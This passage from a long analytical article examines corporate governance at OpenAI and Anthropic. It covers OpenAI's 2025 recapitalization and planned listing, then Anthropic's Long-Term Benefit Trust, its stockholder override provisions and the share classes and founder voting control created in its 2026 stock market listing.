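The agreements also give officials regular information that they previously lacked. The company's senior managers must be available to meet the attorneys general every quarter, and members of a Foundation board committee must be available twice a year. In September 2026 Not For Private Gain judged OpenAI compliant, or presumably compliant, with most of the terms. It considered three terms potentially broken: the safety rule, the duty to supply the Foundation with resources, and the requirement for a majority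 of independent directors. OpenAI had not yet published its first annual report, which was due that autumn.

### Critics' verdict and OpenAI's defense

Not For Private Gain called the result contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission but "a substantial improvement" on the December 2024 plan. The right to appoint directors and the safety rule both improved on that plan.

The nonprofit lost more than it gained compared with the structure OpenAI had from 2019 to 2025. The mission now takes priority only on safety and security, and the nonprofit can no longer manage the business or reserve AGI for itself. The attorneys general may be better off in one respect, because they now have specific promises to check and scheduled meetings where they can ask about them.

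Taylor defended the recapitalization mainly by arguing that it gave the nonprofit "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives". The Foundation could spend more as the company succeeded, starting with a $25 billion commitment to health research and to protecting society against AI's risks. Taylor also called the new structure the strongest mission-focused governance in the industry, but that claim compares OpenAI with its rivals and doesn't address the complaint that OpenAI's own earlier structure was stronger.

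Taylor has a good case on money. Under the caps, the nonprofit might have waited many years for its first payment, or never received one. But its new wealth consists almost entirely of shares in the company it oversees, and it has spent little so far, awarding about $41 million in grants in 2025. In March 2026 it planned to spend at least $1 billion over the next year, which is less than 1% of its stake. Private foundations must distribute about 5%, which would be more than $9 billion, but that rule does not apply to the OpenAI Foundation.

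Taylor's testimony at the Musk trial fits this picture of the Foundation as mainly a funder. He called it a "grantmaking organization" and said that the public benefit corporation was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". His description was accurate about where the staff work, but it is hard to reconcile with agreements that give the Foundation's committee the final decision on whether a model is safe to release.

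### The planned stock market listing

In June 2026 OpenAI confidentially applied for a stock market listing, which let regulators review its prospectus before the public could see it. Fortune (2026) reported that the recapitalization and Musk's defeat in court had removed obstacles to a listing. An analyst told the magazine that OpenAI had few other ways to raise the enormous capital it needed. Altman was not eager to run a public company, but he gave the same reason for listing: "We need lots of capital" (Fortune).

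Later that month Bloomberg reported that the listing might be delayed until 2027. Altman had rejected an earlier date at a lower price and was waiting for a valuation of $1 trillion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to hold out for $1tn*. That would be about 17% above the March valuation. In August OpenAI's finance chief told employees that the company would be public in 2027 or sooner.

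A listing would not automatically change the 2025 terms. Nothing in the California agreement ends the Foundation's Class N rights when the company lists, so public shareholders could not appoint the company's directors. But new investors might ask for changes before buying shares, as earlier investors did in 2024. The Foundation's board could agree to some of these changes after giving notice, and nine of its eleven members also sit on the board of the company, which would be raising the money. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to confirm publicly that the Foundation's Class N powers and the safety committee's contract would survive a listing.

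Even if every term stayed the same, a public listing would let more people challenge the directors, because stockholders of a listed PBC this large need only $2 million in shares to sue over the balancing duty. They could argue that the directors had sacrificed profit by treating a commercial decision as a safety decision, and a court might then have to decide what "safety and security" covers. The risk of such suits would give directors a reason to define the phrase narrowly. On the other hand, a prospectus would probably have to reveal details that OpenAI has kept private, including how much the Foundation's warrant could be worth.

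## Anthropic's benefit corporation and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, 2021 to 2026

Anthropic started in 2021 as a Delaware public benefit corporation, a form OpenAI's business took only in 2025. In 2023 it gave a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the power to elect a growing share of its directors. But a large enough majority of stockholders could apparently change the trust without the trustees' consent.

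### Why the founders chose a PBC

Dario Amodei and six senior colleagues resigned from OpenAI in late 2020 and founded Anthropic in early 2021. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had been OpenAI's vice president for research and wrote most of the OpenAI Charter, according to TIME. Fortune reported that the group left partly because they thought OpenAI was putting commercial products ahead of safety. According to TIME's *Inside Anthropic*, a person who spoke with Amodei at the time said that he distrusted Altman and Brockman. Amodei himself said that he and his co-founders trusted one another and shared the same values.

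Anthropic's founders believed the company could lead on safety only if it also led in technology and sales, according to Morley and colleagues, the outside lawyers who helped design the trust. The founders therefore wanted a legal structure that committed the company to safety and still let investors profit. They chose a public benefit corporation, which can sell ordinary shares with no limit on returns, so Anthropic could raise money without profit caps like OpenAI's.

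The founders' experience of OpenAI's capped-profit partnership probably also influenced their choice of legal form. TIME reported that working at OpenAI made them want to do things differently. But this influence is an inference, because neither Anthropic nor its lawyers mentioned a rejected alternative in their 2023 accounts of the structure.

Anthropic has changed the public benefit in its charter once. Willison (2026) found that the 2021 version committed the company to responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Later versions replaced the quoted words with "the long term benefit of humanity". Both versions treat developing advanced AI as part of the benefit. Directors could rely on the word "responsibly" to delay a model, but they would find less support in the clause for stopping development of advanced AI altogether.

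Brian Israel, Anthropic's general counsel, told TIME in May 2024 that the founders chose to make the company a public benefit corporation because they did not want investors to force them to release a model they weren't sure was safe. Getting the best model to market sooner gives a company a clear economic advantage, while safety researchers become more confident in a model the longer they test it. The form legally allowed the board to wait, but Israel called this "a flexibility, not a mandate".

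### Why they wanted more than a PBC

When Anthropic announced the trust in September 2023, it argued that the larger a company's externalities, the less ordinary corporate governance protects the public. Externalities are costs or benefits that a deal creates for people who are not part of it. Customers, workers and suppliers can bargain with a company for terms that suit them, but the general public has no contract with it and so cannot bargain. Anthropic thought that AI's externalities might be larger than any before, ranging from threats to national security to enormous benefits for health, and that laws had not caught up.

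The PBC form did not solve this problem, because a PBC's directors still answer only to stockholders. Anthropic therefore created "a different kind of stockholder" that can vote for directors but has almost no money at stake.

Anthropic expected the trust to influence rare, high-stakes decisions rather than everyday business, where the company saw little conflict between profit and the public good. For example, the trust could ensure that Anthropic's leaders had good reason to test a future model for catastrophic risks, or to secure it against theft by a foreign government, even if this let a competitor release first.

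The founders planned for such a body almost from the beginning. Anthropic disclosed that its first investment documents, from 2021, already included an earlier version called the Long-Term Benefit Committee, although TIME dated the decision to 2023. The committee was not due to elect a director until 2023, and Anthropic used the time to improve the legal design and look for trustees. The founders therefore already doubted in the company's first year that the PBC form was sufficient.

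Anthropic announced the trust two months before OpenAI dismissed Altman, so the dismissal could not have been a cause either. Amodei told TIME that watching the dismissal made him feel that Anthropic's structure "was the right approach".

### How the trust works

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a purpose trust under Delaware law. Unlike most trusts, which hold property for particular beneficiaries, it has no beneficiaries and exists to achieve the same aim as Anthropic. The trustees must use their powers to ensure that Anthropic responsibly balances stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and its public benefit.

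#### The trustees

The trust has five voting trustees. A Delaware trust institution serves as a sixth, administrative trustee, with narrow powers meant to keep the trust under Delaware law. Anthropic's board chose the first five voting trustees after a year-long search:

- Neil Buddy Shah, the chair, who ran the Clinton Health Access Initiative
- Kanika Bahl, who ran the development charity Evidence Action
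- Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher
- Jason Matheny, who ran RAND, a policy research organization
- Zach Robinson, who was interim head of the charity Effective Ventures US.

The trustees choose their own successors. They must consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive but need not follow their advice. Each trustee serves for one year at a time, so that the others regularly reconsider whether that person should stay.

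When the economist Ben Bernanke joined the Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2026, Anthropic stated that trustees own no equity in it, take no share of its profits and are paid only for their time and service. They therefore have no direct financial reason to favor growth over caution.

The trustees can ask Anthropic for any information or resources reasonably appropriate to their purpose. Anthropic can refuse in some cases, for example to protect customers' confidential information or to avoid an expense plainly out of proportion to the benefit.

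The trust agreement also lets Anthropic enforce the trust, along with groups of stockholders who have held enough of its equity for long enough. Morley and colleagues cited a Delaware statute that permits this but named no public official with the same right. If the trustees neglected their duty, only the company they oversee and its investors would clearly have the right to sue them. At OpenAI, by contrast, two attorneys general can press the Foundation to use its powers for the charity's purpose.

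#### Class T stock

Anthropic amended its charter at the close of its Series C investment round in 2023 to create Class T stock, which only the trust can hold. The stock lets the trust elect and remove a set number of directors. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed for its stock market listing, confirms that the stock carries no economic rights.

At the same time, Anthropic created a board seat for a director elected by Series C and later investors. The company said it did this so that investors' views would be directly represented. The seat probably also made it easier for investors to accept a trust that would eventually outvote them.

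The trust also receives advance notice of actions that could significantly change the company. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, an AI Lab Watch blog post on charter documents obtained from Delaware in June 2024, describes a clause that gives the trust five days' notice before the sale or transfer of stock with at least half of the total votes. AI Lab Watch would have preferred a 2% threshold, because a buyer can gain great influence with much less than half of the votes. Anthropic must also notify the trust before it transfers a sufficiently capable AI model.

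The trustees receive notice of a sale but cannot block it themselves. They can warn the directors or replace the ones they elected. According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), the S-1 states that the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy.

Israel told TIME that even directors chosen by the trust have fiduciary duties to Anthropic's stockholders, and the trust cannot change those duties. As directors of a public benefit corporation, they may balance stockholders' interests with others, but the trust cannot order them to put safety first. OpenAI Group's charter, by contrast, requires directors to consider only the mission on safety and security matters.

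Israel relied on this point in November 2023, when worried investors and customers asked whether Anthropic's board could suddenly dismiss its chief executive as OpenAI's had, and he told them it couldn't. A simpler reason for confidence at the time was that the trust had not yet elected anyone to the board.

### From one director to a majority

Under the 2023 plan, the trust would elect one of five directors at first, then two, and finally three. Anthropic said this gradual approach would give it time to correct an untested structure. It also thought that young companies work best with simple governance, while older ones affect society more and need stronger checks.

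Under the charter's rule for the last step in the schedule, as quoted by a commenter on the forum version of *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, the trust would gain its third seat on May 24, 2027, or eight months after the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion, whichever came first. TIME reported that the company had already passed its fundraising milestones and that the third seat was due in November 2024, so the board must have made its determination around March 2024. Anthropic's fundraising brought the trust's majority forward by about two and a half years.

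The trust filled its seats much later than it could have:

| Trust's seat | When the trust could fill it | Who filled it |
|---|---|---|
| First of five | Planned for autumn 2023 | Jay Kreps, head of the data company Confluent; announced in May 2024 |
| Second of five | July 2024 | Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix; in office by January 2026 |
| Third of five | November 2024 | Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors; in office by April 2026 |
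| Fourth of seven | After the board grew to seven seats | Vas Narasimhan, head of the drug company Novartis; April 14, 2026 |

Narasimhan's appointment meant that directors chosen by the trust held a majority of board seats. The trust had gained the right to elect a majority 17 months earlier, but the appointment still came 13 months before Anthropic's original deadline.

The majority lasted about a month, because Kreps resigned in May 2026. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) presumed he had a conflict of interest. His seat was still empty in late October, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), which relayed a TechCrunch report. At that point the trust had chosen only three of the six sitting directors. The other three were Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela Amodei and the investors' representative, Yasmin Razavi.

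Under the charter, the chief executive breaks ties on the board unless he has a conflict of interest. So for at least five months, Dario Amodei and the two directors not chosen by the trust could have outvoted all the trust's appointees. The trust could have ended this at any time by filling the vacancy.

The trust also had trouble keeping its own seats filled. Matheny left in December 2023, and Christiano left before he took a US government job in April 2024. The trust had replaced neither by the middle of that year, leaving it with three trustees instead of five. AI Lab Watch had asked why the first appointment of a director took so long. The vacancies may explain some of the delay in choosing directors, although Anthropic has not given them as a reason.

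Bahl and Robinson ended their terms in January 2026, when the legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar joined, according to Anthropic (2026). By late October Cuéllar had also left, and Shah was the only one of the original five trustees still serving. The other trustees were Bernanke, the national security expert Richard Fontaine and the physicist Christopher Stubbs, and one seat was vacant.

All four people the trust put on the board had led large companies or managed their finances, which suggests that the trust did not want a confrontation with investors. The directors may still take safety seriously, but their careers give investors little reason to fear that they would disregard the business.

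### The stockholders' override

The trust's independence depends on who can change its terms. In 2023 Anthropic disclosed "failsafe" provisions that let a sufficiently large supermajority of stockholders change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. Morley and colleagues described three ways to make a significant change:

- The trustees and the stockholders agree to it.
- The trustees and Anthropic's directors agree to it, but only until the trust can elect a majority of the board.
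- A supermajority of stockholders approves it, with or without the trustees.

The lawyers did not explain why the directors' power to agree to changes expires. The likely reason is that trustees who had elected most of the directors would otherwise influence both sides of the agreement.

Anthropic said it needed the override because the trust was an experiment. It wanted a structure that would be hard to undo when the stakes were high, but thought such a new design was unlikely to be right on the first try. The supermajority required for an override would rise as the trust gained power, because by then Anthropic would have more experience and the stakes would be higher.

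Another reason, according to Morley and colleagues, was to protect stockholders from the trustees. This probably matters more in practice. Trustees would presumably agree to fix an obvious flaw, so the stockholders' power to act without them is useful mainly when the two groups disagree or the trustees have stopped doing their job.

Harvard legal scholars Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter have defended the override on these grounds. In a May 2026 article for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, they called it a "kill switch" that stockholders could use to end the trust and remove the directors it had appointed. They compared Anthropic with the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's, whose independent directors could overrule its parent company, Unilever, to protect the brand's social mission.

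In 2021 those directors refused to renew the contract of Ben & Jerry's Israeli licensee, against Unilever's wishes. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and the decision hurt investors, as Unilever lost more than $20 billion in market value over the following months. The directors also failed to stop the sales, because in 2022 Unilever gave the licensee permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel.

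Fried expects the override to prevent such a conflict at Anthropic. He said in Gioino's *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (2026) that the trustees don't want to lose their positions, so they will back off if investors strongly object to their plans. They can still push the company in a certain direction, but not too far.

Fried and Reiter also suggest, in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, that the danger they describe can explain why Anthropic adopted the override. The timing makes this possible, because the Ben & Jerry's dispute took place while Anthropic was revising its design. But Anthropic and its lawyers did not mention Ben & Jerry's in 2023, so the connection is the scholars' inference. Their evidence is also thin, since they count only three companies that have tried such a structure, and Fried accepts that Anthropic's has not been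 tested.

### Could the trust be powerless?

AI Lab Watch thought the same threat might leave the trust powerless. Anthropic had not published the trust agreement or the size of the supermajority, so outsiders could not tell how easily stockholders could override the trust. A few large investors might together control enough shares to do so. Even if stockholders never used this power, the trustees might avoid doing anything to displease them.

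AI Lab Watch also inferred from Anthropic's silence that the details were probably embarrassing, since the company could easily publish a few percentages. The silence is suggestive but not strong evidence, because companies keep many harmless agreements private. AI Lab Watch objected to the secrecy rather than to a check on the trustees as such, and it accepted that someone might need to step in if the trust collapsed or abused its power.

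Fried and AI Lab Watch largely agree about how the override would work. Both expect trustees to hold back if enough investors object, but they disagree about whether this is desirable. Fried worries that trustees could damage both the company and the mission. AI Lab Watch worries that the trustees will yield when caution would cost investors a lot of money, which is when Anthropic meant the trust to act.

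#### Who held the votes

Amazon and Google had together invested about $6 billion by 2024, but Israel told TIME that they could not force a change because they held no voting shares, so their stakes would not count toward a supermajority. A person familiar with the matter said that each owned less than 15% of the company. Holders of an earlier class of stock could not vote either. The failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX had bought much of that stock.

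This answers the concern about those two companies, but it also means that the remaining stockholders could reach a supermajority with a smaller part of the company. Suppose Amazon and Google together owned 28% of the shares, and every other share had one vote. Holders of 85% of the votes would then own only about 61% of the company:

85% × (100% − 28%) = 61.2%

#### What the 2024 charter required

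The certificate that AI Lab Watch obtained supplied some of the missing numbers. To change the charter's provisions on the trust, stockholders could meet either of two tests, both of which became harder in November 2025:

| Period | Approval by separate groups | Approval by total votes |
|---|---|---|
| Before November 2025 | A majority of the founders' voting common stock, of Series A stock and of other voting preferred stock | 75% |
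| From November 2025 | 75% of the founders' voting common stock, 50% of Series A stock and 75% of other voting preferred stock | 85% |

The vote count excludes Class T stock and nonvoting shares. Before November 2025, the test that counted each group's votes separately required only simple majorities. AI Lab Watch thought Anthropic's phrase "sufficiently large supermajorities" was misleading if it referred to this test.

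From November 2025, both tests let founders who acted together and held more than 15% of the votes block investors from overriding the trust. If the trust agreement used the same thresholds, as Morley and colleagues' description suggests, Fried's picture of an investors' kill switch is too simple, because in practice investors would probably have needed the founders' support.

Three-quarters of the board, or four directors on a board of five, also had to approve a change to these parts of the charter. Once the trust had filled three seats, weakening it would have required votes from at least two of its own appointees, and the trust could have removed them first if it learned of the plan in time. AI Lab Watch concluded that this gave the trust a lot of protection against changes to the charter, but not necessarily against changes to the trust agreement.

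#### What the 2026 charter leaves out

Anthropic amended its certificate again in September 2026, and loops published a reading of the new version on October 7. The amended certificate had no provision that let other stockholders override the trust. It allowed Class T stock to be converted into ordinary common stock, but only with the trust's consent and a supermajority of several classes of stock. Since Anthropic had described an override, loops inferred that it was in the unpublished trust agreement.

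Delaware law supports this inference. The board must propose any charter amendment, so an override that needed only stockholders' votes would not work well as a charter amendment. A private trust agreement has no such limit, so stockholders might be able to replace the trustees, or tell them how to vote, by amending the agreement and leaving the Class T stock unchanged.

However, TIME reviewed the incorporation documents in 2024 and reported that they contained the override. Morley and colleagues also wrote that the charter, the trust agreement and the related contracts all used the same amendment process. TIME may have been describing the thresholds that AI Lab Watch found, or Anthropic may have changed the charter since then. Either way, the 2026 charter doesn't show that stockholders had lost the override, because Anthropic and its lawyers had both confirmed that it existed.

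The override appears to be in the trust agreement, which makes the secrecy more serious. Anyone can request Anthropic's charter from Delaware, but the trust does not have to file its agreement publicly. Someone who read only the charter would conclude that nobody could weaken the trust without its consent. The charter also mentions a separate voting agreement that Anthropic had not published. According to loops, that agreement might require the trust to choose directors in a certain way, though nothing in the charter shows that it does.

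One of AI Lab Watch's original concerns was that large stockholders might use their right to enforce the trust to take control of it. Its author became less worried about this, and later reported on the forum that an independent person had called the right a normal feature of Delaware law, relevant only if the trustees broke the trust's rules. The author had not verified this claim.

The trust's governing terms were still secret on October 22, 2026, while Anthropic was presenting itself to stock market investors, according to Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article. Four days later, Anthropic filed its S-1. The filing described how the trust would work after a listing, and it also described a new class of stock that would give the founders 50.1% of the general vote.

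## How Anthropic's 2026 stock market listing changed who controls it

Anthropic remained a Delaware public benefit corporation when it went public in November 2026. Its stated benefit is the same, and its directors must still balance the same interests. With the listing, a new entity owned by the seven co-founders gained a majority of the general stockholder vote, which elects three of the seven directors. Investors lost the one board seat they used to fill themselves. The Long-Term Benefit Trust still elects the other four directors.

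### From the draft filing to the sale

Anthropic gave regulators a confidential draft of its prospectus on June 1. It said this gave it the option to go public, depending on market conditions. OpenAI filed its own draft the same month but was soon considering a delay until 2027.

News came out in August that Anthropic was preparing stock with extra votes to help insulate Dario Amodei and the other co-founders from outside shareholders, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. No Anthropic leader had held extra votes before. Amodei owned only about 2% of the company, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power For Founders Ahead of IPO* (2026), so he couldn't have kept control through his existing shares alone.

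In September, Anthropic asked its shareholders to approve a plan to give its seven co-founders voting control, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. The plan was modeled on the arrangement at Palantir, a data analysis company whose founders hold their votes through special stock. Its stated purpose was to protect Anthropic's long-term safety mission, according to The News International's *Anthropic IPO* (2026).

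Anthropic filed its prospectus publicly on October 26. On November 18 it set the price at $83 a share (Anthropic, 2026). Trading began on the Nasdaq the next day, and the sale closed on November 20.

Public investors bought 1.127 billion shares for about $93.5 billion, according to Anthropic's closing announcement (2026). About $2 billion of this went to existing stockholders who sold some of their shares. In a separate private sale, seven companies paid $26.0 billion for another 313 million shares, bringing the total to about $119.5 billion. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reported a record offering of $81.3 billion, larger than SpaceX's. That figure excludes the private sale and the extra shares the underwriters had an option to buy.

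Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion after fees, according to the final prospectus, as reported in Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026). Google, Microsoft and five companies from the chip industry (AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Nvidia and TSMC Partners) bought shares in the private sale. All but Micron and TSMC Partners already supplied Anthropic with chips or computing capacity, directly or through partners. The new shares sold to these seven buyers carry no general voting rights.

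### The five share classes

Anthropic now has five classes of common stock, which it set out in its October filing. Only Classes A and N carry economic rights. The other three, Classes E, F and T, exist to assign votes.

| Class | Who holds it | What the holder votes on | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public shareholders and the co-founders, among others | General matters; the whole class shares 49.9% of the vote | Yes |
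| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| F | The co-founders' company, which has the only share | General matters, with 50.1% of the vote | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has the only share | Election and removal of the trust's directors | No |

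After the sale, Amazon owned 14.6% of Anthropic and Google owned 13.4%, before a slight dilution from the underwriters' extra shares. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that Anthropic's own Public Benefit Fund received about 5% of the company as 846.8 million Class N shares. These three holdings, about a third of Anthropic's stock, have no general vote.

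Class N shares generally convert to Class A when their owner sells them to an unaffiliated buyer. If Amazon sold its whole stake on the market, the buyers would gain votes, but only from the 49.9% that all Class A holders share, so the founders would keep their 50.1%.

### What the general vote decides

An investor who buys 10% of all Class A shares gets 10% of that class's votes:

10% × 49.9% = 4.99% of the general vote

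That 4.99% counts toward only three of the seven board seats, because the investor has no vote on the trust's four. Even if every Class A holder voted together against the founders' company, they would lose 49.9% to 50.1%. Anthropic warned investors that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter".

The founders have more than 50.1% of the general vote in practice, because they also own Class A shares. Each of the seven has about 240 million, which makes about 1.7 billion altogether. If the Public Benefit Fund's shares are 5% of the company, Anthropic has roughly 17 billion shares, and the founders own about 10% of them. Since a third of all shares have no general vote, the founders probably hold around 15% of Class A. That would bring their total to about 57% of the general vote.

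The founders also gained influence over the board. According to loops, before the listing, holders of common stock elected Dario and Daniela Amodei as directors, and holders of voting preferred stock elected Yasmin Razavi. The general vote now fills all three seats.

| Board seats | Who filled them before the listing | Who fills them now |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Holders of common stock | General vote, in which the founders' company has a majority |
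| 1 | Investors with voting preferred stock | General vote, in which the founders' company has a majority |
| 4 | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Long-Term Benefit Trust, with an extra approval for one seat |

Without Class F stock, the founders would probably have lost seats instead of gaining one. Private investors' preferred shares usually turn into common stock when a company lists, and the founders would then have held about 15% of the votes in a single general vote.

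The general vote also matters for mergers and charter amendments, which under Delaware law normally need approval from both the board and the stockholders. The founders' company can block either one but cannot pass it without the board, where the trust's directors can outvote the other three.

### How the founders' company votes

The single Class F share belongs to a limited liability company (LLC). Its first members are the seven co-founders: Dario and Daniela Amodei, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Tom Brown, Christopher Olah and Sam McCandlish. A majority of the founders who remain members decides how to vote the share, so four of the seven can direct all 50.1% of the vote. New Class A stock doesn't dilute the founders' vote, as Popular AI explained, so the LLC would still have 50.1% if Anthropic doubled the number of Class A shares.

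If the founders can't reach a majority, the LLC's votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. For example, if Class A holders support a proposal by 60% to 40%, the LLC's 50.1% splits the same way and the proposal passes with 60% of the whole vote. An investor with 10% of Class A then in effect decides 10% of the result instead of 4.99%. If all seven founders vote yes or no, one side must have a majority, so a deadlock would require an abstention, an even number of members, or a choice between more than two candidates.

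The Class F vote ends once the LLC has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days. Until then, the size of the vote does not depend on how many founders remain. If four founders left, two of the remaining three could control a majority of the general vote.

The founders can keep control of the general vote even after giving away most of their shares. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic equity, which would leave the seven with about 2% of the company. Lichtenberg reported that each founder could give away as much as 98% and still have a say over the Class F share. If all seven did so, they would control the general vote with about 0.2% of Anthropic, worth roughly $2.8 billion at the offering price.

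A shareholder can donate shares and keep the right to vote them. Dario Amodei already votes the shares of two charities, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026).

### The trust's four seats

The trust has had the right to elect four of seven directors since February 2026, and it kept that right after the listing. In September Anthropic merged the trust's 1,000 Class T shares into one without changing its powers. The trust's right has no expiration date, unlike the founders' vote.

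The trustees still choose their own successors by majority vote, after giving notice to the board's Nominating and Governance Committee. They can renew one another's one-year terms without limit.

The four directors elected by the trust can outvote the three elected by the founders if all four agree. They could then delay a model or replace Dario Amodei as chief executive, since both are ordinary powers of a corporate board. If one of the four sides with the founders' directors, the founders' side wins 4 to 3. The trustees can remove a director they elected, but until they do, that director can vote against the trustees' wishes.

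The trust could also lose its four-seat majority, because it needs an additional approval to fill one of those seats. If that seat stayed empty, the board could split three to three. Under Anthropic's charter before the listing, the chief executive broke such ties, which gave him the deciding vote for several months in 2026 after one of the trust's directors resigned.

### Who can overrule the trust

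Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from a close reading of the October filing that the founders cannot overrule the trust on their own, but can with the employees' support.

The employees' role explains why Anthropic created Class E stock. Its holders vote only on limited matters, which Popular AI described as specified protections. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) reported that employees would have tie-breaking votes on some corporate issues. If Mowshowitz is right, one such issue is a dispute between the founders and the trust. The founders do not receive Class E stock, so they need other people to agree with them.

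Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, gave a different impression, writing that any change to the structure would need substantial agreement from various parties. Both descriptions could be right, because founders and employees are different groups, and a high threshold for the employees' vote would make their agreement hard to get. But founders and employees work together every day, and neither group represents the public or outside investors.

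The employees are not neutral, because they work for a company that the founders run, and many own stock that could lose value if the trust held back a profitable model. If the trustees opposed a popular chief executive, they could face a staff revolt like the one that brought Altman back to OpenAI in 2023. But employees who believed that the founders were abandoning the safety mission could refuse to help them, and they had no comparable formal vote under the old arrangement.

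Outside investors seem to have lost their influence over whether the charter's provisions on the trust can be weakened. Under the charter terms that took effect in November 2025, weakening them required support from both the founders and other stockholders, so the founders could not do it without investors. On Mowshowitz's reading, the founders now need support from employees instead.

The listing also weakens one argument for Anthropic's structure. According to Fortune (2026), Jesse Fried had considered it a better model than OpenAI's because a supermajority of investors could end the trust. Investors would now probably depend on the founders to use that power for them.

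Before the listing, the override appeared to be in the unpublished trust agreement, so the trust's directors could not block it by refusing to propose a charter amendment.

### The case for insulation from short-term investors

Anthropic argues that its governance will protect its mission from financial interests. A listed company has to publish results every quarter, and its shareholders can sell as soon as they are disappointed. If shareholders could also replace the directors, a board might release a model early to meet a revenue forecast. Founders with a secure majority can accept a lower share price while the company does more testing.

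In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis said Musk's offer for Twitter was so high that its directors would have breached their duties to stockholders by refusing it, even if they had thought he was the wrong person to run a public forum. Directors of a public benefit corporation can weigh the public interest as well as the price.

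At Anthropic, however, even a bidder who bought every voting share could not have elected a majority of the directors while the trust remained in place. The founders' vote therefore adds little protection against a hostile takeover of the board. It does more to protect the other three seats and to stop investors from approving a sale or trying to remove the trust.

Founder control has not generally been bad for investors in technology companies. Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, found that technology companies that had listed since 1980 with more than one class of stock beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class trailed comparable stocks by 2.4 points. This doesn't prove that founder control caused the better returns, because founders of the most promising companies can demand better terms.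 The returns also don't show whether founders use their freedom to protect the public.

Listed public benefit corporations have little track record at Anthropic's scale. Existing ones include the glasses retailer Warby Parker, the insurer Lemonade and the software company Veeva Systems, all much smaller than Anthropic. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, told the Associated Press that the real test would come when the public benefit became costly.

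However the founders vote, Anthropic's contracts also require it to pay about $70.7 billion in the year after September 30, 2026, and roughly $900 billion over a much longer period, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Mowshowitz put its cash before the offering at $131 billion. The $117 billion from the offering would bring that to about $250 billion, so most of the $900 billion must come from future revenue or new financing.

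Some of that financing has conditions. Rijo reported from documents filed with the prospectus that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. After Google's share purchase, Anthropic could still request $10 billion of conditional financing. AMD will release up to another $2.5 billion as Anthropic receives and starts using AMD's chips. These companies cannot vote out a director, but a delay that hurt sales could make it harder for Anthropic to get their money. Zinner found that the contracts' existence alone did not show that any supplier had used its rights to pressure Anthropic. Anthropic's leaders could still be influenced if they expected such pressure.

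### Whom the founders answer to

Ordinary shareholders have almost no formal power over the founders because they can't outvote them, even if the company sells more stock. Nasdaq also classes Anthropic as a controlled company, a status that exempts companies from some governance rules, including the requirement that most directors be independent. Shareholders can sell their shares, but a falling share price has less influence over founders who don't need anyone else's vote and plan to give away most of their stock.

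The listing made it easier for shareholders to sue. In a listed public benefit corporation this large, a shareholder needs $2 million of stock to sue over the directors' balancing duty, which is about 24,100 shares at the offering price. Winning such a case remains very difficult.

When all seven founders are members, four must agree to use the Class F vote, so Dario Amodei and his sister cannot use it alone. But the founders work closely together, so they are a weaker check on one another than an independent body would be.

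The trust's four directors are the strongest evidence that the founders answer to someone, because a united board majority can dismiss any founder from a management job. That check depends on the directors being willing to use it and confident that founders and employees won't then overrule the trust. Investors constrain the founders much less than the trust does.

### Whether the listing weakened the trust

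The trust's formal rights look much the same as before, since it still elects four directors, with no set end date. But the founders took the investors' seat on the board and, if Mowshowitz is right, no longer need investors' help to overrule the trust. This gives the trustees, who used to worry mainly about a revolt by investors, more reason to worry about the founders.

The listing may still have strengthened the trust against pressure for profit. AI Lab Watch feared in 2024 that a few large investors could threaten an override to make the trustees give in when caution was expensive. Such investors can now do little without the founders. Whether this makes the trust safer depends on whether the greater threat to the mission comes from investors who want faster growth or from founders who decide that the mission requires it. Mowshowitz noted that Anthropic's business plan relies on AI speeding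 up its AI research, and that the company says it will fall behind competitors if this fails. The founders may therefore see moving fast as part of the mission, and the trust would be the main body able to disagree.

Some doubts about the trust concern the trustees more than their powers. Kevin Frazier, who directs a program on AI and law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that the structure was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He said that the founders' role in choosing the first trustees might help preserve the mission but also raised questions about the trustees' independence. Only one of the first trustees remains, so the founders' direct influence has faded, but every later trustee was chosen by the first group or its successors.

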